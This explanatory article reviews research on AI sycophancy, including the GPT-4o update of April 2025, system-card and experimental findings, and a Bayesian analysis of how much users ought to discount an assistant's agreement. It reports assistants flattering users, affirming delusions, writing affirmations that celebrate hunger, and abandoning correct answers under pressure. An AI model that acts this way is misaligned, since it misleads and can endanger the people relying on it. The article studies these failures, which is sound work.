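# How users learn to discount AI agreement, and whether the discount is calibrated

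## Why would an AI's agreement need discounting?

In AI research, sycophancy is a system's tendency to agree with, validate or flatter a user when the facts do not warrant it. These systems are mostly chat assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. They run on large language models, programs that learn to write by predicting the next word across enormous amounts of text.

An AI assistant may agree with users even when they are wrong. For example, someone asks for the capital of Australia, and the assistant correctly answers Canberra. When the person replies that they are fairly sure it is Sydney, the assistant apologises and gives Sydney. This kind of agreement is harder to spot in personal matters. Someone who behaved badly in a quarrel with their sister might describe it and ask who was in the wrong, and the assistant commends them for standing up for themselves. Researchers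 can expose this by describing the same quarrel twice, once from each side. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) ran pairs of this kind and counted how often a model told both narrators they were not in the wrong. If an assistant always sided with whoever was asking, its answer would give neither sister any information about who was at fault.

*Alignment Without Understanding* (Du, Xie and colleagues, 2025) defines sycophancy broadly, as excessive or uncritical alignment with what the user asserts, whether that is a fact, a judgment or a feeling. The paper also points out that a sycophantic reply may be accurate. Such a reply is defined by its leaning towards pleasing the user, and a user who wants agreement is sometimes right.

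Researchers at the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy make a different distinction, which LaMontagne describes in *AI Sycophancy*. Numerical sycophancy moves the answer itself towards what the user already believes, while verbal sycophancy is the flattery and reassurance around the answer. A flattering reply can still contain the right number, and a user who looks only for flattery will miss a plainly worded forecast that has been shifted towards the figure they had in mind.

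### How training produces it

Developers first train a model to predict text, then fine-tune it on examples of good replies, and then apply reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that last stage. The model writes several replies to a prompt, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of reply more likely and low-scoring kinds less likely. The signals cover correctness, helpfulness and safety, and also whether users like the reply. Rewarding replies that users like can encourage sycophancy, because people tend to enjoy hearing that they are right, and someone who cannot check an answer will struggle to mark down a mistake that pleases them. Naveed and Fain cite evidence that human preference data can favour replies that agree with the user even when those replies are no more truthful. Each such rating nudges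 the model towards agreement in general, including agreement with people who are wrong, even if nobody intends it. A human flatterer is usually after something, as Du and colleagues observe, whereas an assistant's flattery comes from its training data, objectives and design, so there is no motive for a user to detect.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In the spring of 2025, ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users and ran on GPT-4o. OpenAI released an update to that model on April 24 and 25. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including better use of the assistant's memory of past chats, fresher data, and an extra reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that these changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

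Users quickly noticed the change. According to LaMontagne, the model had become almost impossible to disagree with and would find a way to approve of a risky business idea. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* relays a Bloomberg report of a user who pretended to have an eating disorder and asked ChatGPT for affirmations celebrating hunger, which it wrote. OpenAI itself said the effects included validating doubts, fuelling anger and encouraging impulsive actions.

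On Sunday night, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation starts. On Monday, April 28, it began a full rollback to the previous version, which took around 24 hours. Its first public explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, described the withdrawn update as "overly flattering or agreeable" and blamed too much attention to short-term feedback.

The longer post-mortem is more revealing because it covers what happened before the launch. The new model did well in OpenAI's automated tests, and the small number of real users who tried it seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, and it sided with the trial users. Their approval does not prove that they believed everything the model told them. But neither user satisfaction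 nor OpenAI's automated tests revealed a fault that became obvious to the public within a weekend.

After the rollback, Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* took up the story, following a New York Times article about people sent into a spiral by chatbot conversations. One of them was Eugene Torres, and the press later reported the case of Allan Brooks. Both men had delusions that grew as ChatGPT affirmed them. People who follow the news now have good reason to know that an assistant's agreement may be little evidence that they are right.

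### How sycophantic assistants are now

Leading models have improved since then, though it is hard to say by how much. Developers publish a system card, a document of test results and safety findings, with each major model. In the card for GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o, OpenAI reported significant advances in reducing sycophancy. In the card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic called sycophancy "markedly improved" over Sonnet 4.6 but added a caveat about "wet blanket" responses, which seems to mean the opposite fault. Training against flattery can make a model too discouraging, and a user who corrects for flattery will then correct in the wrong direction.

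Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, one model released with two levels of safeguards, describes how the company makes such judgments. An investigator model runs about 4,100 sessions with the model under test, using some 2,100 written scenarios and often playing a user. A separate judge model then scores the transcripts on several dozen traits. Because the judge scores conversations even for traits that were unlikely to come up in them, the absolute numbers are hard to interpret, and Anthropic uses them mainly to compare models. A user can learn from such a comparison which of two assistants flatters less, but not how often either would agree regardless of the truth. Anthropic also found this model less honest under pressure than its recent predecessors. It complied more often with system prompts that called for false but low-harm statements, a form of deference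 closely related to deferring to the user.

Two days after that card, in early September, OpenAI published its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). It opens with the seven most important things to know about the launch's safety, which include hacking ability, resistance to manipulation and the monitoring of misbehaviour, but not sycophancy.

Outside researchers give firmer numbers, but for smaller or older models. Naveed and Fain tested GPT-5.4-mini, one of OpenAI's smaller models, on a set of contested questions about language-processing research. With no special instructions, it sided with the user's stated view 71.7% of the time. An assistant that ignored the user entirely would still match about half the time on evenly split two-way questions, so the worrying part is the excess over half. The rate fell to 54.8% when they told the model to put accuracy ahead of agreement, and rose to 89.5%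 when they told it to put agreement first.

Their other test is closer to the Canberra example. The model answered factual questions, and a simulated user then repeatedly pushed a different answer. Under that pressure, the model was accurate 59.6% of the time without instructions, 81.9% with the accuracy-first instructions, and 8.7% with the agreement-first instructions. The versions differed only by a paragraph of instructions, which users of a commercial product usually never see.

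The user's wording also affects how sycophantic a reply is. *Ask Don't Tell*, a paper from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), compared replies to yes-or-no questions about hobbies, relationships, mental health and medicine with replies to the same content rewritten as statements. GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the replies, and two other models graded them. Questions drew almost no sycophancy, while statements scored 24 percentage points higher. Sycophancy also rose with how certain the user sounded, so "I am convinced" drew more of it than "I believe". GPT-4o was notably more sycophantic than the two newer models. Having the model rephrase the user's statement as a question before answering reduced sycophancy more than telling it not to be sycophantic. The study tested only single exchanges on matters without a clear right answer, so the 24-point difference should not be applied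 directly to factual checking.

An AI's agreement may need more discounting in longer conversations. In *Models Can Critique Delusions in Isolation but Revert to Affirming Them*, Luthra (2026) tested a handful of models, mostly Claude Haiku 5.5, on simulated users with delusional beliefs. A model correctly criticised a claim when shown it by itself, but affirmed the same claim in the middle of a conversation. When Luthra prompted it to be honest, it pushed back for a few turns and then drifted into agreement again. Luthra suspects that the model is continuing the pattern of its earlier validating replies, but has not tested this, and the study is small.

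An AI's sycophancy rate varies with the model and its hidden instructions, with how the user phrases the request, and probably with how long the conversation has run, so there is no single rate a user could look up.

### Too little, too much, or the right amount

Suppose a bakery owner concludes from a year of receipts that opening on Mondays loses money. Before changing the hours, the owner gives an assistant the figures and the reasoning and asks it to check the conclusion. The assistant replies that the reasoning is sound. The owner has read about GPT-4o's sycophancy and must decide how much weight to give the reply.

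The conclusion may be wrong, perhaps because Monday's ovens also bake the bread for Tuesday's wholesale customers. If the owner takes the reply at face value and closes on Mondays, that is over-reliance, which means accepting AI advice that is wrong. If the conclusion is right but the owner dismisses the confirmation as flattery and keeps losing money every Monday, that is under-reliance, or rejecting AI advice that is right. LaMontagne describes the two as attitudes, blind trust and dismissiveness. Defining them by outcome lets an experimenter count them, but a person who accepts everything without thinking then shows no over-reliance until the assistant makes a mistake.

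A discount is the reduction in weight the owner gives the reply because of doubts about where it came from. The discount is calibrated when it matches how weak the reply is as evidence, given how the assistant behaves. If this assistant would have called almost any reasoning sound, the owner should end up about as sure as before asking. If it catches most mistakes of this sort, the owner should give its approval much of the weight it would have without those doubts.

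Blanket discounting means giving less weight to everything the assistant says, including statements that are still informative. Suppose the assistant had instead pointed out that the receipts leave out the wholesale orders. A bias towards agreement does not produce that kind of reply, so the bias is no reason to doubt it, although the assistant may have misread the figures. An owner who has decided that chatbots cannot be trusted ignores the objection and closes on Mondays, which is the same decision that flattery would have led to.

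News of sycophancy could therefore lead people to discount AI agreement too little, by about the right amount, or entirely. A headline about GPT-4o gives the bakery owner a reason to discount it, but no information about how much.

### Trust and reliance

Experiments on this question measure trust and reliance, which are easy to confuse. Trust is what people say about the AI, usually as a rating on a scale, and reliance is what they do with its answers. LaMontagne quotes a survey by the software company SAP in which 74% of senior executives put more confidence in AI advice than in advice from family and friends. That result measures trust, but not how many of them have changed a decision because of what an assistant told them. People can also rely on an AI they say they distrust. The bakery owner may tell everyone that chatbots are unreliable and still close on Mondays because one of them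 agreed.

Naveed and Fain randomly assigned 200 people to four versions of the same assistant: one told to be accurate, one mildly sycophantic, one strongly sycophantic, and one with no special instructions. Each person discussed three policy questions with it, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard, and reported their opinion and confidence before and after. People rated the version told to be accurate as less respectful and less satisfying than the other three, and less trustworthy than the uninstructed one. Strong sycophancy did not detectably reduce trust. The four groups did not differ significantly in how often they changed their minds, although people who used the version told to be accurate were more likely to lose some confidence than those who used the uninstructed one. In a companion study, 198 people revised emails with feedback from the same four versions,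 and the quality of the final emails did not differ significantly either.

The discussion study had about fifty people per group, so it could have missed a modest difference in opinion change. The policy questions also had no right answer, so neither changing one's mind nor refusing to could count as over-reliance or under-reliance. Still, the ratings changed while opinions mostly did not, so ratings alone would have given a different picture. Ratings can also miss how a conversation affects people afterwards, such as the added certainty about their own side of a quarrel that Cheng and colleagues measured in a study in *Science*. Recognising flattery does not always stop it from working, since Du and colleagues cite experiments in which people warmed to praise from a computer even when they recognised that it was insincere.

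To judge whether a discount is calibrated, researchers need to know which answers were right and how people responded to each. The MIT group is running an experiment of roughly this kind. The researchers adjust the assistant's answers using both numerical and verbal sycophancy, ask participants how confident they were at the start and how much sycophancy they recognised, and measure how far their judgments shift and how good their decisions are. They do not assume that less reliance is always better. They think that someone with little confidence or expertise may benefit from relying on even a sycophantic assistant, while someone who already relies too much may not.

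## How much should agreement from a sycophantic source count?

The bakery owner has to decide how much to change their confidence after the assistant calls the reasoning sound. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a belief in light of evidence, gives an answer if the owner knows how likely the assistant is to give that reply when a user is right and when a user is wrong. The first probability divided by the second is the likelihood ratio. If the ratio is 1, the reply carries no information. The owner converts the original belief to odds (60% is 60 to 40, or 1.5), multiplies the odds by the ratio, and converts the result back to a percentage.

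### What a yes is worth

Suppose the assistant has a sycophancy rate s, the share of replies in which it would agree with the user whatever the truth. In the rest, it judges the question on its merits and is right with probability a. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) use the same kind of mixture for the simulated chatbot in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*.

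If the owner is right, the assistant may agree automatically, with probability s, or because it judged correctly, with probability (1 − s)a. If the owner is wrong, automatic agreement is just as likely, and the assistant may also agree by mistake, with probability (1 − s)(1 − a). The likelihood ratio of agreement is therefore

(s + (1 − s)a) / (s + (1 − s)(1 − a)).

If an assistant's honest judgments are right 90% of the time and it is never sycophantic, it is 9 times as likely to agree with a user who is right as with one who is wrong. That ratio falls to about 1.73 if the assistant agrees regardless of its judgment half the time (s = 0.5), and to 1.20 if it does so 80% of the time (s = 0.8). After the assistant agrees, a user who started out 60% sure should be 93% sure in the first case, 72% in the second and 64% in the third.

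The middle figure is easier to understand by counting. Suppose 100 owners are each 60% sure, and 60 of them are right. With s at 0.5, the assistant agrees with 57 of the 60 who are right and 22 of the 40 who are wrong. It therefore agrees with 79 owners, of whom 57, or 72%, are right.

Sycophancy rates this high are realistic for some assistants. When users are right half the time on two-way questions, the assistant's overall agreement rate is halfway between s and 1. If those conditions held for the contested questions that Naveed and Fain put to GPT-5.4-mini, its s was about 0.43 with no special instructions, 0.10 when it was told to put accuracy first, and 0.79 when it was told to put agreement first.

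A more capable assistant would not help much. Even if its honest judgments were never wrong, the ratio could not exceed 1/s, where s is the fraction of the time it agrees automatically. If it agrees automatically half the time, its agreement can at most double the owner's odds.

### What an objection is worth

The assistant objects only when it isn't agreeing automatically, so it objects to a wrong conclusion with probability (1 − s)a and to a right one with probability (1 − s)(1 − a). The factor (1 − s) cancels, so the ratio is a/(1 − a), or 9 to 1 in favour of the owner being wrong, for every s except s = 1, where the assistant never objects.

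Among the 100 owners, an assistant with no sycophancy would object to 42, of whom 36 are wrong and 6 are right. With s at 0.5, it would object to 21, of whom 18 are wrong and 3 are right. Sycophancy halves the number of objections but leaves the remaining ones as trustworthy as before, so in both cases an owner who was 60% sure of being right should become 14% sure after an objection.

Suppose the owner has learned that the assistant is sycophantic and applies the discount for s = 0.5 to everything it writes. The owner then gives the objection a ratio of only 1.73, so their estimate falls only to about 46%. The gap between 46% and 14% is the error caused by blanket discounting, and it grows with the discount.

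| Sycophancy rate s | Ratio of agreement | Belief after agreement | Belief after an objection | Belief after an objection, with a blanket discount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.00 | 93% | 14% | 14% |
| 0.2 | 3.29 | 83% | 14% | 31% |
| 0.5 | 1.73 | 72% | 14% | 46% |
| 0.8 | 1.20 | 64% | 14% | 56% |

*All beliefs start at 60%, and a is 0.9.*

At 46%, the owner would still narrowly change course. An owner who started at 70% would not, because the blanket discount leaves that owner at 57%, still inclined to close on Mondays, even though the chance that the conclusion is right has dropped to 21%. Psychologists would call this a response bias against advice in general, which is different from discernment between good and bad advice.

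Discounting every reply, including objections, can be worse than discounting none. A belief's error can be measured as its squared distance from the correct probability, averaged over all the replies an owner might get. If the owner starts at 60% and s is 0.5, taking every reply at face value gives an average error of 0.035, while discounting every reply gives 0.022. If s is 0.2, taking replies at face value is better, with an error of 0.007 compared with 0.010. At this lower s, the assistant flatters less and objects more often, so the owner gains less by doubting its agreement and loses more by doubting its objections. General suspicion that people learned from GPT-4o in April 2025 could therefore do more harm than good with a less sycophantic assistant.

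### Careless sources and yes-men

In an influential 2003 model, the philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann suppose that a source is either perfectly reliable or a randomiser, whose reports are unrelated to the truth, and that the listener does not know which. Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn (2020), in *Formal models of source reliability*, explain that a randomiser can favour one kind of report, although it is usually modelled as a coin toss.

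Whether blanket discounting is a mistake depends on that lean. Suppose the owner thinks the source is equally likely to be reliable or a randomiser. If the randomiser tosses a coin, a yes has a likelihood ratio of 3 in favour of the owner's conclusion and a no has a ratio of 3 against it, so it is correct to discount both equally. If the randomiser always says yes, a yes has a ratio of only 2, while a no is conclusive because only a reliable source could have produced it. The formula for the sycophantic assistant is this always-yes case with an allowance for honest mistakes. The owner therefore needs to know how the assistant goes wrong as well as how often. Someone who has only heard that "chatbots are unreliable" may assume that the errors are random and discount objections that should get full weight.

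The same mistake affects what the owner learns about the source. In Bovens and Hartmann's model, each report changes the listener's trust in the source as well as their belief in the conclusion. For example, an owner might be 60% sure of the conclusion and 50% sure that the source is reliable before hearing it agree. If the owner assumes that an unreliable source answers by coin toss, trust in the source rises to 55%, because a reliable source was somewhat more likely to agree. If the owner assumes that an unreliable source always agrees, trust falls to 38%.

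Erik Olsson's later model allows a source's reliability to range from always right to always wrong. In both models, the listener raises or lowers trust in a source according to how well its report fits what the listener already believes. Merdes and colleagues call this expectation-based updating. The alternative is outcome-based updating, in which the listener checks past reports against what happened, as researchers do when they measure the accuracy of a pregnancy test.

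Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow (2018) used simulations to test expectation-based updating in *How good is your evidence and how would you know?*, and the 2020 paper extended the test to Bovens and Hartmann's model. Each simulated listener received ten reports from one source, and the researchers ran every combination of settings 1,000 times. Listeners who started with no view on the question and revised their trust as they went were about as accurate as listeners whose trust was fixed at 0.66. Listeners who began with mild trust in a consistently wrong source could not discover that it was wrong.

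Expectation-based updating works especially badly with a sycophantic assistant, because the assistant's replies fit the user's beliefs by design. A user who doesn't already suspect automatic agreement will take every flattering reply as more evidence of the assistant's good judgment. The simulations did not include a sycophantic source, but they suggest that consistency with one's own opinions is a poor substitute for checking outcomes.

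Repeated agreement is also easy to overcount. Three yeses, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.73, would take the owner from 60% to 89% if they were independent. But an assistant may just repeat its earlier answer in a conversation, and then the second and third yes add nothing to the 72% the owner reached after the first. Merdes and colleagues note more generally that treating reports from one source as unrelated gives them the wrong weight.

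### Advisers with something to gain

These models take the source's faults as given. Economists have asked where such faults come from and how much information gets through when both sides know about them. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a better-informed sender advising a receiver, who then makes a decision that affects them both. The receiver knows that the sender's interests differ somewhat from their own.

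Suppose the bakery needs a new oven and only the salesman knows what size. Every size from 0 to 100 is equally likely, and he would like the owner to buy one 10 units bigger than the bakery needs. Each person's loss is the square of the difference between the size bought and the size that person prefers. If the owner took exact figures at face value, the salesman would add 10. An owner who expected this would subtract 10, so the salesman would add more, and the owner would soon learn nothing from exact figures.

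The salesman can still credibly give the owner coarser information, but at most whether the need is below or above 30. The owner then buys the middle of the range, size 15 on hearing "small" and size 65 on hearing "large". The boundary is 30 because the salesman has no reason to prefer either message when the true need is exactly 30. He would like to sell a 40, which is halfway between 15 and 65. If he wanted to oversell by 25 units or more, he could convey nothing about the need.

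Crawford and Sobel prove that this pattern holds in general, with a sender who has a stake in the decision in effect reporting only which range the truth lies in. Under further assumptions, advice becomes more informative as the two sides' interests get closer. Kono and Kandori's *Corrigendum* (2021) corrected errors in the proof that such outcomes exist, but the theorem still holds.

The owner in this story is not misled on average, but learns less detail because the salesman is biased. The same is true of an owner who applies a calibrated discount to a sycophantic assistant's agreement. If the owner's confidence rises from 60% to 72% after the assistant says yes, that belief is accurate, but the owner has learned much less than an honest assistant could have taught. The comparison is loose, since an assistant has training rewards instead of a commission.

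A yes-man's bias depends on the opinion of whoever is asking, unlike that of a salesman who wants every customer to buy a bigger oven. Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, shows how a firm can create this bias unintentionally. The firm needs workers to put effort into finding things out, but it can judge their work only subjectively. Overcoming Bias' *Why Yes Men* explains the mechanism. A boss has a rough estimate of some number, and a worker can produce a better one by working hard. If nobody will ever learn the true number, the boss can reward the worker only for coming close to the boss's own estimate. This encourages effort, because a careful estimate will tend to be close to any other reasonable one, but it also rewards the worker for finding out what the boss thinks and shading the report towards it.

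A rater who cannot check an AI's answer is in the same position as this boss. Prendergast concludes that a firm may do best to give up incentive pay to keep its workers honest. But Ewerhart and Schmitz show in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts* that a well-designed contract can make the worker both exert effort and report truthfully. If something similar holds for AI training, sycophancy comes from how developers reward their models and is not an unavoidable result of using human feedback.

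Overcoming Bias also argues that Prendergast's account doesn't explain why bosses with yes-men make their opinions plain, when a boss who understood the problem would hide their opinion until the worker had reported. Its explanation is that bosses want to show dominance, or have bosses of their own who will judge them by whether their subordinates agree with them. A chatbot user usually has no such reason to reveal an opinion. If the owner asks whether the figures show a profit or a loss on Mondays, without hinting at the answer, the assistant has nothing to agree with. In the formula, s then falls to zero, and either answer has a ratio of 9. This fits the UK AISI result that questions drew almost no sycophancy.

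Prendergast's worker also differs from the assistant in the formula because the worker shades a report towards the boss's view instead of dropping it. Suppose the owner guesses that Monday sales are 200 loaves, and the assistant estimates 100 but replies 150. If the owner knew that the assistant always moved halfway towards the owner's guess, they could work back to 100. They couldn't do this if the assistant just said "yes, 200". Shaded numbers can therefore keep more information than a verdict, as long as the shading is regular enough for the user to undo.

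### Where the formula stops working

The calculation so far uses one fixed value of s, but the rate of sycophancy changes with the subject. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) used an automatic grader to examine about 38,000 conversations in which people asked Claude what to do in their own lives. The grader found sycophancy in 9% of them, but 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. The rate was 18% when the user pushed back and 9% otherwise. These are shares of conversations with some sycophantic behaviour, which is not quite the same as s. If they were values of s, and a were still 0.9, the ratio of agreement would be about 5 for personal advice as a whole and 2.1 for spirituality.

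Small changes of wording also affect agreement in ways users could not easily guess, so an assistant that resists one leading question may not resist another. In *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, Parikh (2026) asked 106 models to confirm personal choices, such as a cat's name, with a one-word answer. "Luna is the better choice, maybe?" drew 27 percentage points more agreement than the same sentence ending in "right?". Many newer models agreed less often with the "right?" version than with a neutral question, which looks like healthy resistance to leading questions. But adding "I've settled on Luna" before the neutral question raised agreement by 24 points on average, with increases in 105 of the 106 models.

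Wording affects agreement on factual questions as well as on matters of taste. Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026), in *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*, gave 14 open-weight models about 42,000 factual questions, along with a right or wrong opinion from the user. Presenting a wrong opinion as shared ("What do we think the answer is?") cut accuracy by 29 percentage points, to 28%. The next most harmful framing, which credited the opinion to an unnamed expert, cut it by 16 points. Whether users called themselves experts made almost no difference.

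The ratio for a given subject can be measured by putting both sides to the assistant. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (Buchan, 2026) did this with Llama-3-8B, a small and fairly old model. On seven topics, mostly matters of taste such as cats versus dogs, the model agreed 93% of the time on average, whichever side the user took, so the ratio was about 1. On well-established facts, it agreed with true statements at least 55% of the time and with false ones less than 6% of the time, a ratio of 9 or more. A high rate of agreement does not by itself show sycophancy. The model agreed 90% of the time that books are better than films, but it rejected the reverse about as often, so it had a stable preference. The bakery owner could run a rough version of this test by opening a new chat and arguing that Mondays make money.

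Objections can lose their value as well. The ratio of 9 depends on the assistant never objecting automatically, and efforts to reduce sycophancy may make it do so. *SWAY* (2026) reports that telling Claude Haiku and Claude Opus not to be sycophantic made them more likely to disagree with the user. When Buchan altered Llama's internal activity to make it less agreeable, its agreement with true statements, such as that the Earth is round, fell by 20%.

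Even a few automatic objections make an objection much weaker evidence, because sycophancy has already made honest objections scarce. Suppose an assistant agrees automatically in half of its replies and objects automatically in one in ten. The automatic objections lower the likelihood ratio of an objection from 9 to about 3.3, so an owner who was 60% sure should fall to 31% after an objection instead of 14%. Users should then discount objections somewhat, but still less than they discount agreement.

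Models that resist sycophancy can also be too stubborn, rejecting suggestions that are correct. *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) describes a test on 1,000 questions that models had first got wrong. When the user suggested the right answer, models fine-tuned against sycophancy accepted it only 27.4% to 46.7% of the time. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, found the same trade-off in newer models. Claude Opus 5 adopted a user's suggested answer 21% of the time, compared with 78% for Claude Sonnet 5. But Opus 5 also followed sources described as trustworthy only 27% of the time, compared with 98% for Sonnet 5, although half of the suggestions in the test were correct.

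An assistant that ignored the user's opinion would have an s of zero, and its objections would be as good as its own judgment, but that judgment would not benefit from anything the user knew. If the owner has explained that a supplier's contract makes Mondays expensive, and the assistant objects without considering the contract, the owner has good reason to give the objection less weight.

An assistant may instead agree because the user has given it good evidence. In *BASIL*, Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2026) try to separate this from sycophancy by comparing how far a model's stated probabilities move with how far they should move under Bayes' rule. Even reasonable agreement adds little for the user, because it partly reflects evidence the user has already counted.

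Finally, the formula treats a reply as a bare yes or no, whereas most replies come with reasons. Merdes and colleagues distinguish a doctor who tells you that you have a disease from one who passes on the result of a blood test. The result is itself evidence, and the doctor's reliability matters only for whether they reported it accurately. Hahn, Harris and Corner, in *Argument Content and Argument Source*, likewise treat the strength of an argument as depending on both its content and its source. If the assistant says that Monday's wages exceed Monday's takings, the owner can check this against the books and, if it is correct, accept it regardless of the assistant's sycophancy rate.

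Sycophancy may still affect which points the assistant brings up. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes an assistant that picks examples to fit the user's hypothesis. A user who treats them as a representative sample becomes more confident without getting closer to the truth, even if each example is accurate. For example, a bakery owner who wants to close on Mondays could verify every figure in the assistant's reply and still not learn that Tuesday's wholesale bread is baked on Monday.

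## Do users notice excessive agreement, and do they trust it less?

The bakery owner can discount an assistant's agreement only after suspecting that it might have agreed anyway. A single reply rarely shows whether it would have, because an assistant that has checked the figures and one that agrees with everybody can write the same sentence. The owner has to rely on other signs, such as tone, a sudden change of position, or how the advice turns out.

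### Missing it while it happens

In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) tested whether people notice such signs while they work. Twenty-four students who were new to machine learning each tried to fix two faulty programs, using a different chatbot for each. A separate model checked the students' messages for mistaken beliefs. When it found a mistake, one chatbot endorsed it, while the other corrected it. When a message contained no mistake, the two chatbots were meant to behave alike.

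Students spent about 47% of their working time over-relying on unhelpful advice with the sycophantic chatbot, compared with 3% with the corrective one, and their programs performed worse. Yet when asked what differences they had noticed, only 7 of the 24 students described anything like agreeableness. Five mentioned something else, such as formatting, and 12 saw no difference. They rated the corrective chatbot higher for offering alternative ideas, but ratings for helpfulness and reliability did not differ significantly. With so few students, the study could have missed a modest difference.

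Some students attributed the difference to their own prompting. One thought they had done worse with the sycophantic chatbot because they had asked it uninformed questions. The same student said that agreeable chatbots made them wary and that they would rather have a rude one. They already knew about sycophancy but did not recognise it in the chatbot they had just used. Neither heavier use of chatbots nor familiarity with the subject predicted who would notice the sycophancy.

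Another student was sure that their model was not overfitting (memorising its training examples instead of learning a general pattern). The corrective chatbot rightly told them that it was, but the student ignored the advice and later gave the chatbot a low reliability rating because it had blamed overfitting. This is the expectation-based updating that Merdes and colleagues describe, in which people judge a source by how well its claims fit what they already believe.

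### Agreement that raises trust

If people judge sources this way, agreement should make an assistant look better, and in the largest experiments it does. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States for *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. In two, participants imagined themselves as the narrator of a quarrel adapted from a Reddit forum, where readers had voted that the narrator was in the wrong. Each participant read a reply that either endorsed the narrator's behaviour or sided with the voters. In the third experiment, 800 people discussed a real quarrel of their own in an eight-turn chat with a model that either endorsed or criticised what they had done. The endorsing model approved of users' actions about as often as leading commercial assistants do.

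Participants rated the endorsing replies 9% to 15% higher in quality and rated their own likelihood of returning 13% higher. They also rated the endorsing model higher on capability (6% to 8%) and integrity (6% to 9%). Endorsement also led them to rate themselves more in the right, by about 25% in the live chat and up to 62% in the imagined quarrels, and made them less willing to apologise or make amends.

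People often described the endorsing models as "objective", "fair" or "honest". In the second experiment, endorsement had a stronger effect on those who saw the adviser as more objective. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* reports that people also viewed sycophantic chatbots as unbiased, but viewed disagreeable ones as highly biased. A chatbot designed to disagree is biased, so these participants could recognise bias against their views but missed it when it favoured them.

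However, the gap in trust could exist because criticism lowered trust rather than because flattery raised it. Cheng and colleagues compared endorsement with criticism and had no neutral condition, partly because people often read "neutral" replies as approval.

Naveed and Fain's study of policy discussions supports the same conclusion. On a five-point scale, an assistant with no special instructions scored 4.26 for trust, while a version told to put accuracy first scored 3.73. Neither of the two sycophantic versions scored significantly higher than the uninstructed one on trust, respect or satisfaction. But the uninstructed assistant was already fairly sycophantic, so the study doesn't show how people would rate a default assistant that wasn't.

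The version that people trusted less stayed accurate more often under pressure (81.9% against 59.6%). Participants could not have known this, because the researchers measured accuracy in a separate test. Quizzing the assistants would not have revealed the difference either, because all four versions scored between 53% and 55% on general knowledge questions that involved no user opinion.

Users would not have learned much more by telling an assistant about a quarrel, because each narrator would see only their own verdict. The strongly sycophantic version cleared both narrators in 63% of the paired quarrels, compared with 25% for the uninstructed version and 19% for the accuracy-first one.

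Naveed and Fain also point out that their instructions changed warmth and agreement together. The accuracy-first version may have lost users' trust because of how it disagreed, and a more tactful version might have kept it.

### When the flattery is obvious

In *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, Sun and Wang (2026) varied a chatbot's tone and agreement separately. They had 224 people discuss self-driving cars with the chatbot, which began with a balanced overview. After the participant gave an opinion, the chatbot either moved to that side or kept presenting both sides. It also either praised the participant or kept a neutral, professional tone.

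Participants then rated how authentic the chatbot seemed, including whether it was pretending in order to please them. When the chatbot used praise, switching to the participant's view made it seem less authentic than staying balanced (3.55 compared with 4.03 out of 7). When its tone was neutral, switching made it seem more authentic (4.09 compared with 3.71). Higher authenticity ratings went with higher trust, so the researchers estimated that switching indirectly reduced trust when the chatbot used praise and increased it when the tone was neutral. But participants also felt less irritated by a chatbot that switched to their view, and praise made it seem more like a person, both of which tended to raise trust.

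Participants' comments show the same split. Among those whose chatbot both praised them and changed sides, 26 expressed scepticism, and one compared it to a "yes man" whom people tend not to take seriously. A man whose chatbot changed sides in a neutral tone thought it had agreed because "I was making good points". He in effect assumed that none of its agreement was sycophantic, although it had been instructed to take his side whatever he said.

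People noticed even the chatbot's change of sides less than one might expect. They rated how far it had adjusted its opinions to theirs at an average of 4.58 out of 7 when it had done so and 4.01 when it had not, although the researchers had deliberately made the conditions as different as they could.

Users can become more suspicious of an assistant and still be just as convinced by it. In Cheng and colleagues' first experiment, some replies were warm and human-like and others were machine-like. Endorsement raised people's trust in the model's integrity less when the reply was warm, but warmth made no significant difference to how much endorsement changed their view of the quarrel. In the second experiment, people trusted a reply less when they believed an AI had written it instead of a human, but it influenced them just as much. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report in *Warning labels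 shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* that warning labels also lower trust slightly without reliably reducing influence.

Yu and Rau (2026), in *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework*, tested a wider range of flattery. About 1,000 people read accounts of conflicts at work or in private life, each followed by an AI reply at one of five levels. From lowest to highest, the replies criticised the user's view, stayed neutral, offered polite support, strongly took the user's side, or glorified the user. Participants rated each reply on six statements, including that the assistant was "just telling me what I wanted to hear".

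Perceived sycophancy rose with the level of sycophancy, most sharply between polite support and strongly taking sides. Trust and perceived competence rose from criticism to neutrality or polite support, then fell as the replies became more flattering. If trust generally follows this curve, it could help explain the conflicting results. Agreement could raise trust in an experiment that compares criticism with moderate endorsement, but lower it in one that compares an ordinary assistant with a gushing one.

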